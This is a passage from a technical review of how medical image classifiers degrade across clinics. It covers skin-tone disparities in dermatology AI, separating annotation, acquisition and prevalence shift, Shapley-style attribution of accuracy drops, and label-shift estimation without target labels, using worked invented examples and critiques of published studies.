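All three classifiers ranked lesions less accurately on darker skin. They also did much worse on the new photographs than on their original test data, where each had an AUROC of 0.88 or more. The HAM 10000 model could rank the new lesions to some extent but classified nearly all of them as benign, so its threshold evidently did not suit these photographs.

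Pigmentation and label noise are hard to separate because the dermatologists' labeling errors differed with skin tone. On darker skin, they recorded 60% of malignant lesions as benign and 21% of benign ones as malignant. On lighter skin, these rates were 16% and 40%. The overall share of wrong labels was similar, at about 30% on darker skin and 34% on lighter skin, so comparing only the totals would miss this difference.

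A model trained on such labels would learn to classify malignant lesions on darker skin as benign. A model that couldn't detect the signs of cancer on darker skin would make the same mistake. If the test labels also came from dermatologists looking at photographs, a model that reproduced them perfectly would score 100% in both groups while missing 60% of the cancers on darker skin.

The HAM 10000 model's AUROC was 0.15 lower on darker skin, even though biopsies had confirmed every malignant lesion in its training data. Wrong labels on malignant training images therefore can't explain this gap. The training images came mostly from white patients, and all were taken through a dermoscope, the magnifying lens that dermatologists use.

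Rare diseases are another possible explanation. On darker skin, 32 of the 48 malignant lesions were uncommon types, compared with 7 of 49 on lighter skin. With only common diseases included, the dermatologists' AUROC was about the same for both groups (0.80 and 0.81), as was ModelDerm's (0.68 and 0.70). The other two classifiers still did worse on darker skin, but only 16 malignant lesions on darker skin remained, too few for a precise comparison. The dermatologists also found 62% of the common cancers on darker skin, compared with 93% on lighter skin, which suggests that they required stronger signs before calling a lesion on darker skin malignant.

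The researchers then trained DeepDerm and the HAM 10000 model further on part of the new dataset. Averaged over 20 random splits, DeepDerm's AUROC on the held-out images was 0.72 for lighter skin and 0.74 for darker skin, and the HAM 10000 model's was 0.74 and 0.77. Daneshjou and colleagues attribute the original gap to a lack of diverse training data. The experiment shows that the gap can be closed, but besides different skin tones, the new data included rare diseases, biopsy-confirmed labels and photographs from the clinics' own phones, any of which may have helped.

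*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an early version of the study, points out that DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites, so an unfamiliar clinic is a less likely explanation for its errors.

### Dermatology studies from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies suggest that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. In the 2025 version of their study of 2,500 skin cases, Rikhye and colleagues compared photographs taken by clinicians with those taken by patients. The AI system included the right condition in its top three guesses for 74% of clinicians' cases and 71% of patients' cases. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the system's development data, the figures rose to 84% and 79%. Several categories of disease were associated with errors, but demographic factors were not.

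This is weak evidence about very dark skin, because only 63 cases had a recorded skin type of V or VI. It is also weak evidence about cameras. The researchers found no appreciable difference between camera models, but they knew the model for only about 10% of the data.

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four networks by training a simple classifier on each one's internal representation of the images. For a network trained on skin cancer, balanced accuracy (the average share of each class that the model gets right) was 62% on familiar cancer-related images but 21% on SCIN, a collection dominated by other conditions such as eczema and infections. On Daneshjou and colleagues' photographs, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 10 to 18 points across the four networks. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, and another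 did worst on the darkest.

The familiar images came from dermoscopes, whereas SCIN consists of ordinary photographs, so the change of camera may account for part of the 41-point fall. The skin-tone gap is the difference between the best and worst of three groups, each with only 55 to 77 test images, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points in groups that small. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are too small for strong conclusions about the direction of the effect. Their data are compatible with anything from almost no effect of skin tone to a substantial one.

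Measuring skin tone more finely might help. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025), researchers treat it as a continuous quantity, measured on the skin around the lesion. They use the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) · 180°/π

where L* is the lightness of the skin in the image and b* is its position on a scale from blue to yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. With such a measure, the hospital could plot error against skin tone as a curve, much like the dose-response curve for light.

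The angle also depends on the lighting. Suppose a patient's skin has L* = 65 and b* = 15 in a well-lit photograph, which gives an angle of 45°. If the light is halved and the camera doesn't compensate, L* falls to about 48 and b* to about 12, and the angle drops to −8°. This moves the same patient from "light" to "brown" on the usual scale. If clinic B measured skin tone from its dim photographs, it would mistake some of the effect of lighting for an effect of pigmentation.

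*Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) starts from the premise that the skin colour in a photograph combines the patient's skin tone with the lighting and camera settings, so a single number can't describe it. The researchers trained a model on unlabelled skin images to represent these influences as adjustable factors, such as the camera's white balance and the amount of blood in the skin. When they used the model to standardise colours or create extra training images, lesion classifiers performed competitively with those trained by other methods.

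Clinic B could avoid much of the difficulty when it takes the photographs. Staff could include a card with known colours in each picture to measure the effect of the lamp and camera, and they could measure skin tone with a colour meter placed on the skin.

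## How can a drop between two sites be divided among its causes?

A sensitivity test measures one suspected cause at a time. Clinic B's photographs differ from clinic A's in several ways, and its staff may also label differently, so the hospital may want to know how much of the ten-point drop from 90% to 80% comes from each cause. If both clinics have labelled photographs, the hospital can compare the two sets of data to find which parts differ, and then estimate how much of the drop each difference explains.

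### Can a program tell the clinics' photographs apart?

A domain classifier is a model trained to predict which of two domains an item came from. The hospital mixes equal numbers of photographs from both clinics, trains a classifier on some of them to predict the clinic, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the photographs don't differ between clinics, the accuracy should be near 50%. With 1,000 held-out photographs, it would fall between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases. Accuracy above that range shows that the inputs differ.

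Domain classifiers easily tell image collections apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to identify which of three large web collections a picture came from. The best network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and one with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, they split a single collection at random and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could only memorise the training pictures, so the success on the three collections came from real differences between them.

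However, those differences may be trivial. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point out that 20 people who tried the same task were right only 45.4% of the time. The collections' pictures originally differ in size, and shrinking them all to one size leaves traces that a network can detect. Networks could name the source even of computer-generated images with no meaningful content. When the researchers grouped real pictures by content, the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance. Such grouping can miss subtle differences in content, but the result shows that high accuracy reveals little about what differs. At clinic B, the switch from a camera to a phone would probably be enough for near-perfect accuracy, whether or not it affects the diagnosis.

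A real difference in the inputs can also be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns tables of numbers rather than images, examines four datasets on which a model's accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points. All five standard shift detectors still separated the old data from the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

### Training at each clinic and testing at the other

To find out what kind of difference matters, Ianatchkova's master's thesis at TU Delft (June 2026) combines three comparisons:

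1. Train a domain classifier on the images.
2. Compare how often each recorded label occurs at the two sites.
3. Train one model at each site and test both models at both sites.

The third comparison is a two-way transfer test. Here A→B means a model trained at A and tested at B. Besides accuracy, Ianatchkova measures whether the errors lean in one direction. If the classes have an order, such as benign below malignant, then

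net direction = P(Ŷ above Ỹ) − P(Ŷ below Ỹ)

A positive value means the model tends to predict a more severe class than the one recorded. With two classes, correct predictions cancel out, so the net direction is the share of images the model classifies as malignant minus the share staff recorded as malignant.

In an invented example, both clinics see the same kinds of lesions in the same light, but A's doctors record 30% of them as malignant, while B's more cautious doctors record 45%. If each model has learned the labelling habits of its own clinic's doctors, A's model calls about 30% of B's lesions malignant, for a net direction of −15 points. B's model calls about 45% of A's lesions malignant, for a net direction of +15. This reversal is the main sign of annotation shift in Ianatchkova's framework. If the models were only less accurate at an unfamiliar site, there would be no particular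 reason to expect too few malignant calls in one direction of transfer and too many in the other.

| Cause | Domain classifier | Label proportions | Net direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | Near chance | Similar | Small both ways |
| Annotation shift (a moved threshold) | Near chance | May differ | Opposite signs |
| Prevalence shift | Possibly above chance | Differ | Weak or inconsistent |
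| Acquisition shift that can be corrected | Above chance until corrected | Similar | Weak or inconsistent |
| Acquisition shift that alters signs of disease | Above chance, and remains so | Similar | May have opposite signs |

The hospital already has half of the test for the running example. At clinic B, A's model made 100 errors in each direction, so the net direction for A→B is zero. Labelling may still differ, because opposite tendencies can cancel. The earlier counts by lighting give about +7 points for bright photographs and −10 for dim ones, so it is better to calculate the net direction separately for each kind of lighting.

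### When other shifts produce the same reversal

Ianatchkova first tried the framework on artificial data. Each case has a severity drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a label that is positive if the severity is at least 0. The "image" consists of two numbers, one equal to the severity plus random noise with standard deviation 0.5 and the other irrelevant. For annotation shift, the label threshold at B drops to −0.7, so 76% of cases there are positive instead of 50%.

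When B has a lower threshold than A for labelling an image positive, A's model should predict too few positives at B, and B's model too many at A. For the artificial data, the thesis states that A's model over-predicts. This is backwards, because a lower threshold at B can only add positive labels there. The thesis's later X-ray results go in the expected direction.

The figures below are what an ideal classifier would produce in this set-up. The rows with a noise of 0.5 use the thesis's settings, and those with a noise of 2 represent less informative images.

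| Change at B | Noise in the image | Positive labels, A / B | Domain classifier | A→B | B→A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower label threshold | 0.5 | 50% / 76% | 50% | −0.26 | +0.28 |
| More severe disease | 0.5 | 50% / 76% | 62% | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Severity looks lower in the image | 0.5 | 50% / 50% | 67% | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| Lower label threshold | 2 | 50% / 76% | 50% | −0.26 | +0.44 |
| More severe disease | 2 | 50% / 76% | 56% | −0.14 | +0.39 |

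Ianatchkova found that a change in the patients has little effect on the net direction when the images are clear. When the images are noisy, a model relies more on how common each class was in its training data, so A's model predicts too few positives at B, and B's model predicts too many at A. The result closely resembles annotation shift, and the only sign of a different cause is that a domain classifier reaches 56% accuracy instead of 50%. This is a serious problem for dim photographs, which are noisy in this sense.

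An acquisition shift that makes disease look milder also produces the reversal. If dim light at B hides signs of cancer, A's model will classify too few of B's lesions as malignant. B's model will classify too many of A's as malignant because it has learned to associate faint signs with cancer. The equal label proportions in the table show that the threshold did not move, but only if the patients are the same at both sites.

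In such cases, Ianatchkova advises correcting the images, for example by standardising them, and rerunning the whole test. The correction has worked if the domain classifier's accuracy falls towards chance while each model remains as accurate at its own site as before. If the clinics still differ, or if the correction removes signs of disease, the test can't separate annotation shift from acquisition shift without reference labels. Clinic B could also run the test on bright photographs only, though the domain classifier might still identify the clinic from differences due to its phone.

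### Hip X-rays and chest X-rays

The thesis's second experiment used hip X-rays graded for arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence (KL) scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Site A was the original data. Grades of 2 and above counted as positive, so only 7–8% of the hips were positive. Ianatchkova created several versions of site B from the same X-rays, each with a different shift. A's model already over-predicted at its own site, with a net direction of 0.12, so the other values should be compared with that baseline rather than zero.

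For annotation shift, grades of 1 and above counted as positive at B. The domain classifier was right 51% of the time, as expected, since the X-rays were identical. The net direction was −0.02 for A→B, which is below the baseline, and 0.18 for B→A, which is above it.

The evidence that the new labels changed what a network learns comes from B→A, where B's model classified 6 points more of A's hips as positive than A's own model did. The A→B result is less informative because A's model received the same X-rays at both sites and so made the same predictions. Its net direction fell by 14 points only because the new threshold made that many more labels positive, which a comparison of label proportions would have shown without any model.

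To simulate acquisition shift, Ianatchkova blurred B's X-rays and reduced their contrast. The domain classifier was right every time, but both models ranked the hips about as well as before, and the net direction was positive both ways. To simulate prevalence shift, Ianatchkova removed 80% of the hips with grade 0 from B. The domain classifier reached only 53%, and the net directions were small and similar. When this change was combined with the new threshold, the net directions were −0.24 and 0.09, so the reversal was still visible, though much larger in one direction than the other.

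These are favourable conditions, because Ianatchkova introduced every shift on purpose, the sites shared their patients, and the only labelling difference was a moved threshold. If one clinic's doctors were more careless than the other's and made mistakes in both directions, the net direction might not change. The small number of positive hips also makes the values harder to interpret.

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), Cohen, Hashir and colleagues studied real differences between hospitals by training models on four large collections of chest X-rays and testing them on other collections. The models recognised an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs well almost everywhere, but did badly on some other findings, such as "infiltration". The researchers argue that the labels must mean different things at different hospitals, because a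 change in the images alone should not leave more than half of the tasks unharmed. This fits with the results of other teams who relabelled X-rays from one of the collections and generally agreed poorly with the original positive labels, with an F1 as low as 10% for pneumonia.

Cohen and colleagues' argument from performance alone is weaker than it sounds, because a change in the images can also reduce performance on some tasks and not others. For example, blur would hide a fine fracture long before it hid an enlarged heart. They also give the unusual advice that hospitals should not fine-tune a model on local data, because the model may only learn the local labelling habits. At clinic B, that advice would be sound if the labels had changed, but harmful if the lighting had changed.

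### Sharing out the ten points

The two-way test suggests which causes are present but not how much of the drop each one causes. To estimate that, Zhang and colleagues, in *Why did the Model Fail?*, treat the data as the product of several steps, such as taking the images and labelling them. They then estimate what the accuracy would be if only some of those steps changed from how they work at A to how they work at B.

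Here are invented figures for the two clinics. "Labelling" stands for the relation between a photograph and its recorded label, P(Ỹ|X).

| | A's photographs | B's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A's labelling | 90% | 83% |
| B's labelling | 86% | 80% |

Changing only the labelling costs 4 points, and changing only the photographs costs 7. Together they cost 10, not 11, so the size of each effect depends on which change comes first. If the labelling changes first, it costs 4 points (90 to 86). If it changes after the photographs, it costs 3 (83 to 80). The method takes the average over both orders:

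labelling: (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 points

photographs: (7 + 6)/2 = 6.5 points

These averages are called Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised them for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. With n steps, the share of step d is

φ_d = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [drop(S and d changed) − drop(only S changed)]

where S runs over every set of the other steps. The shares always add up to the whole drop. A step that is the same at both sites gets zero, and a change that improves accuracy gets a negative share. The amount of work grows quickly, because five steps already require 32 combinations.

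### Estimating accuracy in cases nobody has observed

Nobody has ever seen B's photographs labelled the way A labels them. The 83% comes from reweighting A's test photographs so that they resemble B's. Suppose for simplicity that the clinics' photographs differ only in how many are dim. The figures for B are those found earlier, and those for A are also invented:

| Lighting | Share at A | Share at B | Agreement at A | Agreement at B |
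|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 84% | 60% | 94.7% | 90% |
| Dim | 16% | 40% | 65.5% | 65% |

Counting each dim photograph from A 2.5 times (40/16) and each bright one 0.71 times (60/84) gives A's photographs B's mix of lighting. Agreement on A's photographs is then 0.6 × 94.7% + 0.4 × 65.5% = 83%. Giving B's photographs A's mix of lighting yields agreement of 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 65% = 86%.

Real photographs differ in countless ways, so Zhang and colleagues obtain the weights from a domain classifier. If it has seen equal numbers from both clinics, the weight of a photograph x from A is

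w(x) = P(clinic B | x) / P(clinic A | x)

A dim photograph with a 71% probability of coming from B gets a weight of 0.71/0.29, or about 2.5, as before. The method reweights the labelling step with another classifier, which takes both the image and the label as input.

This method works only if the data overlap, meaning that every kind of case at B also occurs at A. Suppose A's test set has 1,000 photographs. With the weights above, the reweighted set is about as informative as 700 ordinary photographs, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw². If A had only 10 dim photographs, each would need a weight of 40, and the set would be only as informative as 61. If A had none, no weighting could show how its staff label dim photographs. The method therefore works poorly when a domain classifier is always right, because the two sites then barely overlap. Researchers often reduce images to a limited set of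 features first, but any difference that the features leave out is then counted in the labelling share.

The shares are also imprecise. With 1,000 test photographs per clinic, the 95% interval for the 3.5 points due to labelling runs from about 0.3 to 6.7, even if the proportions of dim photographs are known exactly.

The labelling share covers everything that lowers agreement among photographs with the same lighting, which could include blur from B's phone or harder lesions. The photographs' share may also include wrong labels. The earlier audit found that 14% to 18% of B's dim photographs were mislabelled. If A's staff mislabel dim photographs just as often, there is no annotation shift, but a clinic with more dim photographs still has more wrong labels, and the method counts the resulting disagreements under photographs.

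### Why the direction of cause matters

Zhang and colleagues assume that the hospital knows which steps produced the data and in what order, and that it has recorded every variable involved. They also assume that the steps change independently of one another.

Their argument for needing this knowledge is a small example. A model predicts a number Y as φX, and its loss is the squared error. In one world, Y comes first, with mean μ₁ at the old site and μ₂ at the new one, and X is Y plus noise. In the other world, X comes first with those means, and Y is X plus noise. The average loss rises by the same amount in both:

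(1 − φ)² · (μ₂² − μ₁²)

In the first world the whole increase is due to Y, and in the second it is due to X, so the size of the drop does not show which variable caused it. The example alone does not prove that complete data would also be insufficient, because X and Y vary by different amounts in the two worlds. For that, Zhang and colleagues rely on the result that observational data do not, in general, reveal the direction of causation.

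How the drop is divided depends heavily on the causal direction between class and image. In the earlier two-clinic example, every label is correct and the model recognises 95% of benign and 70% of malignant lesions at both clinics. Accuracy falls from 90% at A to 80% at B because 20% of the lesions are malignant at A and 60% at B. If the class causes the image, only P(Y), the mix of cases, has changed, so it accounts for the whole ten-point drop.

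Now suppose that the hospital wrongly assumes that the image causes the label. It describes each photograph as suspicious or harmless, according to the model's prediction. Suspicious photographs make up 18% at A and 44% at B. They are truly malignant 78% of the time at A and 95% at B, while harmless ones are truly benign 93% of the time at A and 68% at B. From exactly the same data, the four accuracies are now these:

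| | A's photographs | B's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A's relation of label to image | 90% | 86.1% |
| B's relation of label to image | 72.8% | 80% |

The Shapley values are a loss of about 11.7 points due to labelling and a gain of about 1.7 points due to the photographs. The hospital would conclude that B's staff label differently, although every label is right and only the patients have changed. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder form of this error in a simulation where only one step had changed. The method assigned the whole drop to that step when given the correct direction, but divided it between two steps when given the wrong one.

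For skin lesions, as described earlier, the class comes first if the label is a biopsy result, and the image comes first if it is a doctor's judgment of the photograph. A clinic that biopsies only suspicious lesions has both kinds of label in one dataset, so it should split the data by label source before attributing the drop to any cause.

### Does the division help in practice?

In tests where Zhang and colleagues created the shifts themselves, the method assigned the drops to the correct steps. They also tried it on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, which they trained on patients in the Midwestern United States and tested on patients in the South. They had deliberately removed older patients from the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age, and adding older patients to the training data reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. The attribution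 was useful, though simply comparing the patients' ages would also have suggested age as a cause.

For images, the researchers used microscope slides from five hospitals and a model that detects tumours. They assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists label the slides by looking at them. Under this assumption, differences in the images accounted for most of the drops between hospitals. Nobody knows the true division, but the result agrees with earlier findings that methods for adapting to new images help on these slides.

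In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that outline lesions in brain scans. Their data came from 53 patients with multiple sclerosis at four centres, and seven annotators outlined the lesions. In one experiment, they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's. In the other, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. They measured performance with F1 and the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the annotator's, divided by the sum of the two areas. The table gives the drop attributed to each step, with its spread.

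| What differed | Step | Drop in Dice (%) | Drop in F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Annotation | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 12.8 ± 14.8 |
| Annotators | Acquisition | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| Centres | Annotation | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 8.4 ± 9.8 |
| Centres | Acquisition | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

On average, the researchers attributed 1.7 to 4.6 times as much of the drop to the step they had set out to change as to the other step. They conclude that a hospital should standardise annotation when its annotators differ, and scanners when its scanners differ.

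The averages support that conclusion, but they are a weaker guide to any single case. All but one of the spreads are larger than the averages, and for one pair of annotators the attributed drop reached 52.6%. Changing annotators doesn't change the scanner, so the share attributed to acquisition should have been close to zero, but the method attributed a 5.8% drop in F1 to it. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that annotators may have outlined different subsets of patients, or that their habits may have drifted over time. Another possible reason is that the domain classifiers had few patients to learn from. The researchers have not yet tested the method on data with known causes, and they recommend doing so.

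At clinic B, an attributed share of three or four points could therefore easily be an artefact. The hospital could measure the artefact by randomly splitting A's photographs into two halves and running the method on them. Any share that results is error, because the halves differ only by chance.

### Comparing only the photographs that both clinics have

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the need for a causal account by separating only two things: a change in X, and a change in Y given X, where Y in practice is the recorded label. They compare the sites' labelling only on the kinds of images that are common at both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an image x at A and B, the shared distribution is

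s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is largest for images that are common at both sites. A domain classifier again supplies the weights, because the shared images are the ones it can't confidently assign to one site.

With the lighting figures above, the shared distribution is about 75% bright and 25% dim. The drop then has three parts:

| Step | Agreement | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| From A's photographs to shared ones, with A's labelling | 90% → 87.5% | 2.5 |
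| From A's labelling to B's, on shared photographs | 87.5% → 83.8% | 3.7 |
| From shared photographs to B's, with B's labelling | 83.8% → 80% | 3.8 |

The photographs account for 6.3 points and the labelling for 3.7, close to the Shapley values of 6.5 and 3.5. The two methods can differ more when the sites overlap less, because Cai and colleagues never estimate how A's staff would label a kind of photograph that A doesn't have.

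The two parts due to X may need different repairs. If the loss occurs between A's photographs and the shared ones, B has more of the difficult cases that A already knows, and reweighting A's training data may be enough. If it occurs between the shared photographs and B's, B has cases that A rarely sees, and the hospital needs to collect them. Cai and colleagues tested this on census data by training a model to predict employment from a sample with too many people aged 25 or under. When the sample contained some older people, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When it contained none, adding new data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

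Y given X can change even when everyone labels the same way, if X leaves out something that affects the label and differs between the sites. In another test, a model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in Y given X. The change arose because the researchers had withheld people's education, which affects employment and differs between the states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. At clinic B, the missing information might be the patient's age or how quickly the lesion grew, which a doctor who examines the patient uses for the label but the photograph doesn't show.

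The method can also show why a repair failed. One popular technique trains a network so that a domain classifier can't use the network's internal features to tell the sites apart. On satellite images, it reduced the part of the drop due to differences in the features but increased the part due to differences in how features relate to labels, and accuracy at the new site was no better than with ordinary training. At clinic B, such training could lead the network to give dim melanomas and bright moles similar features.

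*ShapShift* (2026) notes in a review of such methods that dividing a drop into two parts is simple but coarse. Finer divisions rely on assumptions about causes or about the form of the shift. The part due to X combines the effects of lighting, cameras and patients, and a pure prevalence shift would appear in both parts, as it did in the example where the direction of cause was wrong. Cai and colleagues allow other variables in place of X. If the hospital uses the class instead, the method measures how much of the drop comes from the mix of cases, which would give the right answer in that example.

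### Drops that an average hides

An attribution for the whole clinic can hide where the loss occurs. In the lighting figures, the difference in labelling lowers agreement by 3.5 points on average, but by 4.7 points on bright photographs and only half a point on dim ones. A hospital that looked for the labelling problem among the dim photographs, where most of the errors are, would find little of it.

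*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure called SHIFT for this situation. The user chooses the smallest group and the smallest drop that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether any group at least that large has a bigger drop than that because of a change in the inputs, and separately because of a change in the outcomes given the inputs. If it finds one, it tests which recorded variables could explain the drop. SHIFT doesn't need a detailed causal account, and it can work with less data because it runs yes-or-no tests instead of estimating how much each cause contributed.

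SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to reject it. With few photographs, the test rejects almost nothing, so a long list may only mean that the sample is small. Singh and colleagues leave it to an expert to find the true cause among the variables listed. SHIFT can only list variables that were recorded, so if clinic B never noted which phone took each picture, the phone can't appear on the list.

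## What can be learned when there are no trustworthy labels?

The methods for breaking down a drop in accuracy from one site to another need labelled photographs from both. A new site may have no labels, or none that the hospital trusts. Suppose the hospital starts using its classifier at a third clinic, C, where nobody has recorded any diagnoses. It has 1,000 photographs from C, the model's predictions for them, and correctly labelled test photographs from clinic A. All figures for C, and the figures for A used with them, are invented.

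### One count, three explanations

In clinic A's test set, 20% of the lesions are malignant, and the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It therefore classifies 26% of A's photographs as malignant (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). At clinic C it classifies 42% as malignant. If π is the share of C's lesions that really are malignant, then

0.42 = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity)

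This is one equation with three unknowns, so many explanations fit. Here are three:

| What changed at C | Malignant lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C sees more cancer, and the model works as before | 40% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C's lamps make benign lesions look suspicious | 20% | 90% | 70% | 74% |
| C sees more suspicious-looking lesions, which are malignant as often as similar-looking ones at A | 31% | 95% | 81% | 86% |

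The difference matters to patients. If C simply sees more cancer, 86% of the lesions that the model classifies as malignant are malignant, compared with only 43% if the lamps are the cause.

The photographs contain far more information than this count, but even complete information about them would not be enough. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that someone who knows exactly how images and labels go together at the old site, and how common each image is at the new one, can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at the new site only if a further assumption leaves a single possible P(Y|X) there. Accuracy is the average, over the new images, of the probability that the prediction is right, and that probability depends on P(Y|X). Estimating accuracy for arbitrary classifiers is therefore as hard as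 finding the best classifier.

Two common assumptions each remove the ambiguity. One is that P(X|Y) stays the same, so that only the mix of cases changes. This is the first row of the table. The other, which researchers call covariate shift, is that P(Y|X) stays the same and only the frequency of each kind of image changes. This is the third row. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which the two assumptions give different error rates from identical data, so no single method can be right under both. (They state that the error rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. The rates coincide if the two classes are equally common at the old site and the classifier's threshold lies halfway between them.)

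A change in labelling is even harder to detect. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) points out that if the inputs are the same at both sites, any estimate from the inputs alone will show no change, however different the labels are. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the new site has the same inputs but random errors in its labels. The model would agree with those labels less often, and no test on the images could reveal why.

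### Estimating the mix of cases from the predictions

If the hospital assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, it can estimate the new mix. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call this black-box shift estimation in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, because it requires access to the model's predictions but not its internal workings. They later learned that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966.

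Let C_ik again be the probability that the model predicts k for an image of true class i. If P(X|Y) is the same at both sites, these probabilities are too, because the prediction depends on the class only through the image. The share q_k of predictions k at the new site is then

q_k = Σᵢ π_i · C_ik, or in matrix form q = Cᵀπ, so **π = (Cᵀ)⁻¹q**

The hospital measures C on clinic A's labelled test set and q on clinic C's unlabelled photographs. With two classes, the solution is

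π = (share called malignant − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the malignant share comes to (0.42 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 40%, as in the first row of the table. The hospital could then retrain the model with weights that match the new mix, counting each malignant example twice (40/20) and each benign one 0.75 times (60/80).

Lipton and colleagues illustrate the need for such a correction with a model that detects pneumonia. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for months the model predicts it in about the same share of patients. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5%. They suspect that the true share is higher, since a model trained when the disease was rare will underestimate its probability in doubtful cases. For example, if the model detects half of all cases and has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the formula gives a true share of nearly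 10%.

The method also requires that every class at the new site occurs at the old one, and that the confusion matrix has an inverse. With two classes, the inverse exists unless the model is as likely to call a benign lesion malignant as a malignant one. Even when the inverse exists, a weak model gives imprecise estimates. If the hospital has 500 photographs from clinic C, the estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way from chance alone. With a sensitivity and specificity of 60% instead of 90%, the formula divides by 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the margin grows to about 22 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that the inversion can likewise amplify small errors in the confusion matrix.

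Wrong labels at clinic A are a more serious problem. Suppose staff there mislabeled 10% of the test lesions in each class, independently of the model's mistakes. Measured against these labels, the model has a sensitivity of 65.4% and a false-alarm rate of 12.2%. The formula then gives (0.42 − 0.122)/(0.654 − 0.122) = 56% malignant at clinic C, although the true share is 40%. A hospital that didn't know about the wrong labels would greatly overestimate the change in its patients.

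If the lamps are the cause, the formula still gives 40%, even though only 20% of C's lesions are malignant. Occasionally the result can be a sign that the assumption is false. If the model had called 5% of C's photographs malignant, the estimate would be an impossible −6%, which only chance or a change in the images could explain. But most wrong estimates look plausible. Newer estimators have the same limitation. For example, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also assumes that P(X|Y) is unchanged.

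### Testing whether the mix or the images changed

Instead of assuming the cause, Roschewitz and colleagues try to identify it. Their procedure combines the model's outputs with features of the images, which come from a separate network that learned to describe images without any labels:

1. Test whether the model's output probabilities differ between the two sites, and separately whether the image features differ. If neither does, report no shift.
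2. Estimate the new mix of classes from the outputs.
3. Resample the old site's images to have that mix.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, conclude that only the prevalence changed.
5. If it remains, the images have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed significantly at first but no longer do, conclude that the prevalence changed too.

The feature test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

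MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within C − 2 × average similarity between A and C

If the two sets of images are alike, images from different sites resemble each other as much as images from the same site, and the result is close to zero. The test repeatedly shuffles the images between the two sets and recalculates the result, which shows how large a value chance can produce.

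The researchers needed both tests because each misses shifts that the other detects. In a mammography dataset, with 250 examinations per test, the test on the network's outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while the test on features detected at least 80% with any trained network. The output test was better at detecting changes in prevalence.

They then measured how often the whole procedure identified the right kind of shift:

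| Actual change | Test images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Acquisition | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
| Acquisition and prevalence, eye photographs | 1,000 | 100% |
| Acquisition and prevalence, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Acquisition and prevalence, chest X-rays | 1,000 | 77% |
| Share of women and prevalence, two chest X-ray datasets | 1,000 | 97% and 75% |

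These results are good for a method that uses no labels from the new site, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers created the prevalence shifts by resampling a dataset, so the images of each class stayed the same apart from any changes they introduced on purpose.

The procedure may work less well when a change in the images affects the predictions. Suppose that C's lamps make benign lesions look suspicious, but the proportion of malignant lesions is the same as at A. Step 2 wrongly estimates that 40% of the lesions are malignant. After resampling, the model classifies 42% of A's photographs as malignant, the same share as at C. The features still differ because of the lamps, so the procedure could wrongly indicate that both the images and the prevalence have changed. It might still detect a difference in the predictions and avoid this mistake, because it compares full probabilities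 instead of counts. But most scanner changes in the mammography tests hardly affected the outputs, so those tests provide little evidence about this case, which matters most to patients.

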